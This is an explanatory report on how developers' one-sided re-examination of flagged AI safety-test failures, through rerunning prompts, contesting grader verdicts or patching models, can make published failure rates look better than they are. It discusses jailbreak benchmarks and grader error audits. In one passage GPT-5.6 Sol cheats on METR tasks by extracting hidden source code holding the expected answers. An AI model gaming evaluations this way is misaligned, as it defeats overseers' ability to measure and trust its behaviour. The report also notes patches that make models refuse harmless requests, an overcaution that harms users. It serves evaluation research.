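# Developers' choice of which flagged AI safety failures to re-examine, and its effect on the published record

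## How a safety failure is flagged, re-examined and published

AI developers, outside evaluators and benchmark organisations test models for safety. In a typical test, the tester sends the model a large set of prompts, some openly asking for dangerous help and others designed to trick it, and counts how often the answers are unsafe. The result is published as a failure rate or a grade, often in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. Before publication, someone can re-examine a result and change it. Re-examination means any second look after the first verdict, whether by rereading the answers, rerunning the test or retesting an altered model.

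Some results have to be re-examined because tests and the verdicts on them contain mistakes. The developer often chooses which results to re-examine, and it has more reason to reopen a failure than a pass. If it corrects only the mistakes that count against it, the published safety record can make the model look safer than it is, even if every correction is right. That record is everything readers can see about the model's test failures, including system cards, benchmark grades, outside reports and corrections.

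### From prompt to published number

MLCommons, an organisation with members from industry, universities and civil society, runs a benchmark that tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Enough of the procedure is public to follow one result from start to finish. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly downloadable models with 264 basic prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Each model received the prompts in plain form and again in disguised versions.

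A role-play prompt might ask for help with a violent crime, and the model might answer with a story whose narrator condemns the crime while describing, step by step, how to commit it. The grader is the person or program that gives the first verdict on an output. An automated grader is often a language model, and in this example it is several language models working in stages. They check whether the answer is a refusal, decode it if it is in a cipher or some other odd format, and give it two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it presents the harm as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. The story scores 0 for acceptance because the narrator condemns the crime, but it scores 2 for practical help if the steps are specific enough to use. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation.

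A flagged failure is a model output or test run that the first grader marked as unsafe or failing. The verdict is yes or no, with no measure of confidence, so a borderline call between "background knowledge" (a 1) and "actionable" (a 2) counts as much in the tally as a flagrant case. Graders both flag safe outputs (false flags) and pass unsafe ones (missed failures). Against human labels, the grader that Maple and colleagues used flagged 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of unsafe ones.

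The raw rate is the share of graded outputs flagged as failures before any re-examination. Across the eight models it was 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. MLCommons then turns each model's rate into a grade, mostly by comparing it with a fixed reference model. A rate between half and one and a half times the reference is graded "Good", and a higher rate, up to three times the reference, is graded "Fair". Small corrections can change the grade of a model near a boundary. For example, a model at 1.6 times the reference rate is "Fair", but changing one in ten of its flagged failures to passes would lower it to 1.44 times and make it "Good".

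A developer overturns a flagged failure when it re-examines the failure and changes it to a pass. The failure rate after such changes is the adjusted rate. System cards can give little detail about how a developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Readers may therefore be unable to tell an adjusted rate from a raw one.

### Four things a developer can do with a flag

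A developer can always let a flag stand. It can also contest the flag by arguing that the test or the grader made a mistake. Often the developer claims that the grader misread the output. In the story above, it would say that the steps are common knowledge and deserve a 1. If the argument succeeds, only the label changes. A third party with access to the output can still read it and disagree, so this is the easiest of the four responses to check.

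A developer can also contest the test item by arguing that the prompt is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the test software broke. If the challenge succeeds, the operator removes or rewrites the item, and should apply the change to every model tested on it, including those that passed. Maple and colleagues, for example, implemented twelve attacks for their own benchmark, found a limitation in how the grader handled one, and left that attack out of the figures for all eight models. If an operator removes an item only from the complaining developer's results, the scores are no longer comparable.

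A rerun sends the same prompt to the same model again. Language models do not answer identically each time, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists that variation among the sources of uncertainty in the benchmark's scores. If the first run hit a software fault, the second is better evidence. But a model that gives a dangerous answer three times in ten will usually pass a second attempt, and the first answer was still dangerous. The effect on the published record depends mainly on whether the new result is added to the old one or replaces it.

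Finally, the developer can patch the model or its safeguards in response to the flagged failure, then retest. This is the only one of the four options that can make the product itself safer. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that precedes the decision to release a model. MLCommons treats any change that affects a system's behaviour from prompt to response as creating a different system, so the rate measured before the patch remains true of the earlier version.

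The retest can also mislead, because a model that a developer has adjusted until it passes fifty particular prompts may have learned those prompts and little else. MLCommons therefore advises developers not to train on its public practice prompts and keeps a separate hidden set of 12,000 per language for official results. A held-out test, made of items not used to find or fix the failures, gives a fairer measure of the patch's effect.

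A developer can respond to flagged failures in different ways and arrive at the same failure rate. Suppose a model has 100 flagged failures in 1,000 outputs, and the developer addresses 20 of them. If the developer rereads those 20 outputs and overturns the verdicts, 80 failures remain in 1,000, or 8.0%. The rate is also 8.0% if the developer reruns the 20 prompts and replaces the originals with passing outputs, or patches the model so that those 20 answers pass and no other results change. (Removing the 20 outputs from the test leaves 80 failures in 980, or 8.2%.) After a rereading, 8.0% means that the grader was wrong. After reruns, it may mean only that the model passed by chance, and after a patch it describes a different model.

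### Who holds the choice

When a developer tests its own models, it controls almost the whole process, including the test items, the grader, which flags to re-examine and which figures to publish. Most safety testing starts with these internal tests. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can complement. The published results can be counts of flags that the developer itself raised. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison depends on OpenAI's own flagging, and outsiders do not have the tasks.

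Outsiders seldom have enough information to check results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In cases that both developers and third parties had reported on, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields that a reader needs to reproduce a result, and the developers 0.0%. The amount of detail also varies within a single report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found that OpenAI's o3 report met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

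An outside evaluator reaches its own verdict but often shows the developer a draft. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation should not be treated as robust formal oversight. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, has put a similar limit in writing. Developers see its report in advance and may identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. SecureBio publishes corrections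 if it discovers errors.

Developers can influence more than the draft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release, according to NPR, although the voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator with so little time will struggle to recheck any result, including a pass. Developers have less influence over evaluations they take no part in. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations, three of which, all on Chinese models, are labelled "No company involvement".

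A benchmark operator's rules can further narrow the developer's options. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice. Because all eight models had downloadable weights, a developer could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. On AILuminate, MLCommons' main safety benchmark, a developer never sees which items its model failed in the official test. It can write to MLCommons about a grade but cannot dispute individual answers.

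MLCommons defends this partly by arguing that the large number of prompts limits the effect of false verdicts. More prompts average out random mistakes, but they don't correct a grader that consistently errs in one direction. Under these rules, re-examination happens before the official run, in a practice test where developers can see how the grader classified each answer and patch accordingly. When it announced the policy, MLCommons said it was balancing a practice test and notice for developers against timely coverage. ARC Prize, another non-profit benchmark operator, states more bluntly that it does not withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request.

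### Two views of re-examination

People who want developers to re-examine flagged failures point to grader error. If a grader flags more than a third of safe answers, the record will include many failures that never happened, and a customer comparing two models may choose the wrong one. Developers are well placed to spot these mistakes because they have the logs and know the settings. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends reviewing detailed results and identifying errors as ordinary good practice. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors. Leaving false flags uncorrected could also hurt users, because one easy way for a developer to avoid them is to make the model refuse more.

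Sceptics accept most of this but object to who does the re-examining. A party with a stake in the result will look for the errors that hurt it, even if it is honest. An engineer may read 100 flagged failures and correctly overturn 30, while the failures wrongly marked as passes go unread. Rechecking only the flagged failures in this way is one-sided re-examination. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying on companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor history in many industries.

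The harm from re-examining only flagged failures depends on the grader. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated grader that rarely raised false flags but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. A developer that re-examined only those flags would have found little to correct and missed most of the grader's errors. FAR.AI's researchers instead did a blind relabelling of every disagreement between the grader and the human labels, in either direction.

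A two-sided sample, in which reviewers re-examine a random selection of both flagged failures and passes under the same rule, would show roughly how much error there is in each group. A developer might object that there are too many passes to read, since a 10% failure rate leaves nine for every flag, but reviewers would only have to read the sample. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who draws the sample and whether the developer must publish the findings.

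### Which direction flatters

In a test of harmful outputs, each overturned failure makes the model look safer. In a capability test, a failure means that the model could not do a task, such as repairing a piece of software, so overturning it raises the model's score. A higher score helps with marketing, but it can also put the model in a higher risk category, because developers use capability scores to judge how dangerous a model is.

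METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating runs can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol did not reach the highest risk level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A developer hoping for a modest risk rating would have had good reason not to re-examine those failures.

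High risk ratings do have drawbacks for developers. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its own model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that after more evaluations the company had placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. In this case, OpenAI's re-examination led to a result that was bad for its release schedule. This is only one case, though, and a company can also sell strong cyber capabilities.

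Low capability scores can also support a developer's safety argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. If a grader wrongly marked tasks as failed, those errors would strengthen this kind of argument until someone re-examined the tasks.

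The same refusal can be a pass on a safety test and a failure on a capability test. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published results for one set of biology tasks both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. Whether refusals are counted can change how models rank. On another of SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts at a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. A safety grader that stopped reading at the refusal would pass such an answer, and scoring it zero on a capability test would understate what the model can do. Both mistakes make the model look safer, so a developer worried about the model's risk rating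 has little reason to re-examine either.

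## What re-examining only the failures does to a failure rate

How far re-examining only the failures moves a failure rate depends on how often the grader errs in each direction. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of outputs that are actually unsafe. Nobody running a real test knows p. The grader wrongly passes a share m of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones.

Unsafe outputs that the grader catches contribute p(1 − m) to the raw rate, and safe outputs that it flags by mistake contribute (1 − p)f:

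raw rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Now the developer rereads the flagged failures, leaves the passes alone, and overturns a share c of the false flags. If it never overturns a flag that was right, only the second term shrinks:

adjusted rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − c)(1 − p)f

The missed failures, a share pm of all outputs, appear in neither rate, because they are all among the passes.

Epidemiologists have long used the raw-rate formula for imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for automated graders, and anyone who knows m and f can solve it for p. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use it at Pinterest to study how labelling errors distort the measured share of views that go to rule-breaking content, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

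### A grader that flags too much

Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the grader has the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured, with a miss rate m of 16.4% and a false-flag rate f of 37.9%. In a test of 1,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The grader flags 84 of the unsafe outputs, misses 16, and flags 341 of the safe ones. Those 425 flags give a raw failure rate of 42.5%, more than four times the true rate, so the case for re-examination is very strong here.

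If the developer overturns all 341 false flags, 84 failures remain and the adjusted rate is 8.4%, so the rate goes from far too high to somewhat too low. The adjusted rate matches the true rate when c is about 95%. At that point the developer has overturned 325 false flags and left 16 in place. Those 16 offset the 16 missed failures, so the total is right although 32 labels are wrong. Overturning any more false flags makes the model look safer than it is.

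These error rates are only an illustration. They come from responses to jailbreak prompts, which are hard to grade, and can't hold across a whole benchmark. If the grader flagged 37.9% of safe answers (f = 37.9%), even a perfectly safe model would have a raw rate of 37.9%, and less safe models would score higher. The raw rate across all the models under attack was 18.65%, so f must be much lower overall.

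A developer might also read only the flags for an innocent reason. In this example four flags in five are false, so most flags that a reviewer opens lead to a correction. The 16 missed failures are scattered among 575 passes, so a reviewer would have to read about 35 passes to find one. A reviewer with limited time and no stake in the result, told to find as many grading errors as possible, would start with the flags and might never get to the passes.

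### A grader that misses more than it invents

If the grader instead flags only 1% of safe outputs and everything else stays the same, it still catches 84 unsafe outputs and misses 16, but it raises only 9 false flags. The raw rate is 9.3%, already below the true 10%. If the developer overturns the 9 false flags, the rate falls to 8.4%. Each correction is right but moves the published rate further from the truth. The corrections would still help people who read the individual transcripts, since more of the labels are correct, but would leave those who read only the rate worse off.

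The raw rate understates the true failure rate p whenever (1 − p)f is smaller than pm, meaning that the grader raises fewer false flags than it misses real failures. Dobi and colleagues express this condition as a threshold that p must exceed, f/(m + f). With a false-flag rate f of 37.9%, the threshold is about 70%, so few models would reach it. With f at 1%, it is 5.7%, and the same grader can be too harsh on one model and too lenient on another. At that lower f, a model that fails 2% of the time would have a raw rate of about 2.7%, while a model that fails 30% of the time would have one of about 25.8%. Overturning false flags lowers the safer model's rate to 1.7% and the more dangerous model's rate to 25.1%, which is even further below its true rate.

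Some automated graders err mostly by flagging too many cases. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow company policies, compared an automated grader with two human annotators on 207 cases. The grader marked 77% of them as violations and the humans marked 20%. The grader raised 121 false flags and missed 4 violations, which implies that it caught 38 of the 42 violations the humans found. Rereading only the flagged cases and overturning all 121 false flags would have lowered the grader's rate to 18%, close to the humans' 20%.

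*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect human rights, found the opposite pattern for most of its graders. Missed violations outnumbered false flags in every configuration when Grok, Gemini or Fanar was the grader, while false flags outnumbered misses throughout when ChatGPT was. A developer contesting false flags on that test would therefore make the rate less accurate with any of the first three graders, but more accurate, at least at first, with ChatGPT. Fanar's own safety filter also often blocked it from judging the violating cases. If a tester drops outputs that have no verdict, unsafe ones disappear from the count before any re-examination begins.

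Automated graders can have a much higher miss rate than false-flag rate. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), they checked feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs and recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. These rates may not carry over to safety grading. But if a safety grader missed 75% of failures and wrongly flagged 4% of safe outputs, and the true failure rate was 10%, the raw failure rate would be 6.1%, and overturning all the false flags would lower it to 2.5%.

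False flags matter most when real failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.1%, with a labeller that catches 90% of violations and flags 0.1% of acceptable content. About half of the items it flags are false flags, and the measured rate is 90% too high. They therefore treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect. Before accepting the rise as genuine, staff rerun the labelling on the same sample and send the most influential flagged items to experts. This rule is one-sided but defensible in this setting, because removing every false flag in the example would change the rate from 90% too high to 10% too low. The procedure has no similar check for a sudden fall, though Pinterest also sends a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers, who could catch missed violations.

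The table applies the formula to these cases. In the PROBE row, the true rate is the human annotators' count.

| Case | True rate | Raw rate | Half of false flags overturned | All false flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard jailbreak responses (m = 16.4%, f = 37.9%) | 10% | 42.5% | 25.4% | 8.4% |
| Same grader with few false flags (f = 1%) | 10% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Error rates as in *Beyond Consensus* (m = 75%, f = 4%) | 10% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
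| Agent policy violations in *PROBE* | 20% | 77% | 48% | 18% |
| Rare violations, example from Dobi and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.09% |

Even if reviewers judge every flag correctly, the adjusted rate falls short of the true rate by pm. That gap is small if the grader misses almost no unsafe outputs. Suppose a tester sets a grader to be suspicious, so that it flags half of all safe outputs but misses only 2% of unsafe ones. At a true rate of 10%, the raw rate would be 54.8%, and correct review of the flags would bring it to 9.8%. Probably the strongest defence of one-sided re-examination is that it works well after a first stage that catches nearly every unsafe output, though it works badly after one that doesn't.

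### Two developers, one failure rate

Equally safe models can have very different published failure rates if one developer contests more flags than the other. Suppose two models each have a true failure rate of 10%, and the same grader scores both, with the hard-jailbreak error rates. If one developer successfully contests every false flag and the other contests nothing, the formula gives published rates of 8.4% and 42.5%. A customer would conclude that the first model is five times safer.

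Contesting flags can also hide a real difference between models. A model that was unsafe half the time would have an adjusted rate of 41.8% if its developer overturned every false flag. It would look slightly safer than the model that was unsafe one time in ten and whose developer contested nothing. If both developers contested every flag, or neither contested any, the rates would be wrong but the safer model would still have the lower one.

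Contesting false flags can lower a developer's failure rate by at most (1 − p)f, so a grader with few false flags leaves less to contest. With f at 1%, the same two developers would publish 8.4% and 9.3%. But testers have a reason to accept more false flags. Maple and colleagues tuned their grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, and they note that this tends to increase the number of safe responses flagged. That choice adds error to the raw rate and gives persistent developers more to contest.

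So far the reviewers have been perfect. Now let them also overturn a share w of the flags that were right:

adjusted rate = (1 − w)p(1 − m) + (1 − c)(1 − p)f

If the reviewers overturn every false flag in the first example and also 10% of the true flagged failures, the adjusted rate is 7.5%. Overturning a true failure is an easy mistake to make when the reviewer works for the developer and the response is borderline, such as a story that gives half-specific instructions. Reviewers can also leave false flags standing, which raises the rate. If a reviewer makes both kinds of mistake, the total might be roughly accurate by luck, and readers could not tell this from the total alone.

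### Reruns

Rerunning only the failures can lower a failure rate even when the grader makes no mistakes. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of drawing an unsafe answer every time a tester sends it, the first run gives about 200 failures. If the tester reruns only those 200 prompts and replaces the old answers with the new ones, about 40 failures remain, and rerunning those 40 leaves about 8.

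The record now shows 8 failures in 1,000, or 0.8%, but over the three rounds the model failed in 248 of its 1,240 answers, or 20%. The record understates the failure rate because the model was retested only on the prompts it had failed. This happened without anyone misreading anything or falsifying an answer.

Someone trying to misuse the model can do the opposite and keep asking until an answer is unsafe. With three attempts at each of the 1,000 prompts, about 488 prompts would produce at least one unsafe answer. The 0.8% figure is the share of prompts that fail three times in a row, which is not normally what a customer or regulator wants to know.

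The size of the effect depends on how consistent the failures are. If 200 of the prompts always fail and the other 800 never do, the count stays at 200 however many times the developer reruns the failures. If 400 prompts fail half the time and the other 600 never fail, the count falls from 200 to about 100, then to about 50. A developer that publishes the count after every round therefore lets readers see how consistent the failures are, which they can't tell from the last count alone.

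The bias disappears if the tester runs every prompt the same number of times and averages all the results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this, counting each answer as a separate trial and defining the failure probability as the average over repeated answers to the same prompt under the same settings. In the 1,000-prompt example, running every prompt three times would give about 600 failures in 3,000 answers, or 20% again.

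Rerunning the passes matters because some of them fail on later runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked at harmful prompts that had passed their first five runs. With no safety instruction, 21 of 277 such prompts produced an unsafe answer in later runs. With a basic safety instruction, only 2 of 309 did. A tester who reran only the failures would have found none of these unsafe answers, though the second result suggests that some systems have few of them.

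### Patches

Suppose instead that the developer patches the model so that it no longer fails on the 200 prompts. Retesting on the same 1,000 prompts gives a failure rate of 0%, which is accurate for those prompts. But if the patch taught the model to refuse only those 200 requests as worded, 1,000 new, similar prompts would still produce about 200 failures. If the patch also prevented half of the similar failures, the failure rate on new prompts would be 10%. A developer that combined the original prompts with 1,000 new ones would report 5% in that case, and 10% if the patch had not generalised at all.

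*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a test for this problem built from 400 confirmed jailbreak failures, 50 from each of eight openly downloadable models. The models were set to always pick the most likely next word, so a prompt that failed would fail again on a rerun. For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, changes of punctuation or case, and misspellings) and 10 harmless prompts with similar structure or wording. A good patch makes the model refuse the original prompt and the harmful variants and still answer the harmless ones.

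Canesse and colleagues applied the test to four methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs. They found that those that strongly suppressed the harmful variants could make the model refuse many harmless neighbours, even when its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Such a patch would look perfect if tested only on harmful prompts, because a model that refuses everything has a 0% failure rate on them.

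False flags make this worse. In the first example, 341 of the 425 flagged outputs were safe, so a developer that patched every flagged output without rereading it would mostly teach the model to refuse to give safe answers. Rereading before patching is therefore useful, even when the developer doesn't change the published rate. The 16 missed failures would not reach the team writing the patch either way.

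Some evidence suggests that performance on familiar prompts can overstate performance on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters designed to separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 new prompts written for the study. The public prompts may have been in the filter's training data, but the new prompts were also harder, because a plausible context hid their purpose, while the public ones were openly harmful. Some of the 57-point drop is probably due to difficulty, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

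### Formal models of neighbouring problems

As of late 2026, no published model or simulation seems to address one-sided re-examination of AI test results specifically. The closest work is on content moderation and selective publication in science.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, examine in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* what successful appeals against post removals show about a platform's mistakes, given that the users who appeal are not a random sample. Each successful appeal is one wrongful removal, so the total number of wrongful removals is at least the number of successful appeals, whoever chose to appeal and why. If some share ε of the successful appeals should have failed, this minimum falls to (1 − ε) times the count. In their example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%, against a declared limit of 3%. The platform has exceeded its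 limit unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

The argument transfers fairly directly to safety tests. If a developer contests flags selectively and wins 100 times, the grader raised at least 100 false flags, whatever the developer's motives. But the wins don't establish how many other flags were false or how many failures the grader missed. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed user reports of posts a platform wrongly left up give a minimum for what it missed. For an AI test, the equivalent would be unsafe outputs that the grader passed and outsiders then found. A record that contains only the developer's successful challenges therefore gives a minimum for false flags but not for missed failures.

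Two of the paper's conditions matter for AI tests. First, a reversal shows that the original verdict was wrong only if the second reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence. A developer that rereads flags under a more generous definition of "unsafe" has changed the rule, even if it calls the results corrections. Second, a low number of reversals doesn't show that the original verdicts were good, since perhaps nobody appealed. The paper is theoretical and has no data from Meta or anyone else.

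*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a situation closer to reruns, in which a researcher can draw repeated estimates before submitting one and the field is more likely to publish results in one direction. Published results are biased in that direction even without extra draws. Extra draws make the bias worse when the selection is mild, but reduce it when the selection is severe enough. This result depends on the model's details, and the model does not describe a developer that always publishes its own system card. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reruns always mean more bias in the literature as a whole, where outsiders or developers may also be choosing which reports appear.

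### The size of the bias

The arithmetic shows the direction of the bias and when it appears. Its size in a particular system card depends on p, m, f, c and w, and a reader usually has at most one or two of the rates they produce. A published adjusted rate of 8.4% could come from a perfect grader and a model that fails 8.4% of the time. It could also come from the first example, where the true rate is 10%, or from a grader that misses 75% of failures and a model that is unsafe about a third of the time. If the developer also published the raw rate, readers could see how many flags it had overturned, but they still wouldn't know m.

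A reported failure rate of zero is no more informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated grader for AI agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation. The grader caught only about 18% to 22% of the failure patterns, and the paper concludes that a reported rate near zero from such a grader gives no information about the true rate without separate human checks. A developer using such a grader can correctly overturn the last few flags and report no failures even though its model fails often.

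Audits that check only failures miss successes that were scored wrongly, even when outsiders do them carefully. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. These were capability tests, in which an AI agent tries to complete tasks on a computer. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, either because the checker had rejected a valid solution or because the task was broken. The researchers state that their audit can't estimate how many successes were wrong. Suppose an agent fails 500 of 1,000 tasks. Correcting 15.3% of the failures would raise its success rate from 50% to almost 58%. If 15.3% of its successes were wrong too, correcting both would bring the rate back to 50%.

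The formula also treats m and f as fixed, but they can change with the model and the prompts. *PROBE* trained an AI auditor to provoke policy violations. The automated grader's flags for one violation, changing a customer's records without asking, rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a simple rule-based check confirmed none of them. The auditor had become better at drawing false flags. A developer that measured f once, on an earlier model, could be badly wrong about how many of its new flags are false.

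The share of errors that reviewers find may also depend on what they expected to see. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) asked applicants for research jobs at the World Bank to estimate the effect of a teaching programme from data in which 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s got a wrong answer, and the researchers randomised whether this first answer was the positive effect that earlier studies had led applicants to expect or a surprising negative one. About 7.8% of applicants caught the mistake when the result was expected, and about 1.4 percentage points more did when it was surprising. That is an increase of 18%, though the evidence is borderline (p of about 0.05).

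If AI developers behave similarly, some one-sided re-examination would happen unintentionally, because developers would recheck surprising failures but not expected passes. However, the applicants had no reason to prefer a positive effect to a negative one, whereas a developer rereading its own model's failures prefers passes as well as expecting them. The experiment does not measure how much that preference adds to the one-sidedness.

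## Audits of graders and test items

Researchers estimate a grader's error rates by having people carefully read outputs that the grader has judged. A developer deciding whether to contest a flag needs to know the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on both those error rates and how rare real failures are.

Sometimes the test item is faulty, which can invalidate the verdict on every model that attempts it. Most of the safety test audits below deal with misread outputs, and much of the evidence about faulty items comes from coding tests.

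### The labels behind MLCommons' error rates

Maple and colleagues measured the miss rate of 16.4% and the false-flag rate of 37.9% using 859 hand-labelled responses, which came from 15 prompts, ten jailbreak attacks and twelve models. Nine reviewers first labelled the same 40 responses independently. On the final verdict, safe or unsafe, their reliability score was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reliability was much lower on the two scores that lead to the verdict: 0.54 for how far the response presents the harm as acceptable, and 0.63 for how much practical help it gives. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819 responses.

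Reviewers can disagree on the scores and still agree on the verdict. If one reviewer gives a story a 2 for acceptance and a 1 for help, and another gives it a 1 and a 2, both call it unsafe, because a 2 on either scale is usually enough. The difference between a 0 and a 1 never affects the verdict. But a developer that contests a flag usually has to argue about a score, which is what reviewers agreed on least, so the outcome of a close case may depend on which reviewer reads the response.

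The error rates are uncertain. Forty responses is a small sample for measuring agreement, and most of the labels reflect one person's habits. The team also used the labels to choose among several graders, and the grader that does best on one set of labels will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. The labeled set includes no responses to two attacks that MLCommons added later.

Maple and colleagues write that the rates of false flags and misses are both well above their target. They chose the combination of models with the best balance of the two errors and accepted many false flags to keep misses low, because they consider a miss the safety-critical mistake. False flags are the mistakes that developers have a reason to contest.

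MLCommons expects grading against a reference model to offset some of the error, since the same grader scores both models. If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, the models stay in the right order, but the differences between them shrink. For example, if the reference model is unsafe 10% of the time and another model is unsafe 20% of the time, the true ratio is 2 and the second model should get a "Fair". With a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-flag rate of 10%, which is low enough to fit the benchmark's overall results, the raw rates would be 17.4% and 24.7%. The ratio would then be 1.4, and the second model would get a "Good".

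Maple and colleagues also caution that the errors may vary between models, attacks and kinds of harm, in which case even the order could be wrong. Partly for this reason, MLCommons withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm.

### Audits that read both flags and passes

Several smaller studies had people label both the outputs that a grader flagged and those it passed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work. A human annotator checked the verdicts of the automated grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of responses, each pair having one response written with the memory and one without. Of the 287 responses with memory that the grader flagged, the annotator judged 112 safe (39%). Of the 568 it passed, the annotator judged 2 unsafe.

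Re-examining only the flagged failures would have barely distorted the failure rate here. The raw rate was 33.6% and the annotator's was 20.7%, while overturning all 112 false flags would have given 20.5%. Without memory, the grader was wrong about 35 of 114 flags and missed 4 failures. It did worst on the label that mattered most to the study, memory-induced failure, which it applied wrongly in 80 of 161 cases.

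*SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making models that take audio input refuse harmful requests. Annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the model, the defence or the grader's verdict. They found that 43 of the 226 flagged responses were false flags and 3 of the 274 passes were missed failures. In all 43 false flags, the model clearly refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate. The topic apparently triggered the flags. A developer who contested these flags could easily get them overturned.

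In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how a prompt's language and its framing in time affect safety, most of the grader's errors were instead missed failures. Two safety experts labelled a stratified random sample of 270 responses, with good but far from perfect agreement (0.69 after correcting for chance). The grader made 10 false flags and missed 26 failures, mostly subtle harms. The paper reports these as rates of 3.7% and 9.6%, but those are shares of all 270 responses. The grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses. The study's figures imply that it flagged about 180 responses and passed about 90, so roughly 6% of its flags and 29% of its passes were wrong. As with the grader that FAR.AI described, a developer reading only the flags would have found little to correct.

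### Audits that read only the flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has 6,642 human labels, far more than any of these studies, but all of them are for responses that an automated grader had flagged. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four openly downloadable models, either plainly or through one of several automated attacks. They did not label the responses that the grader passed because their labelling budget was limited and nearly all of them would have been plain refusals.

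By the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of the flagged responses harmless and 1,437 harmful, so 78% of the flags were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) They counted a response as harmful even if it complied only partly, with many caveats, or gave instructions that would not work.

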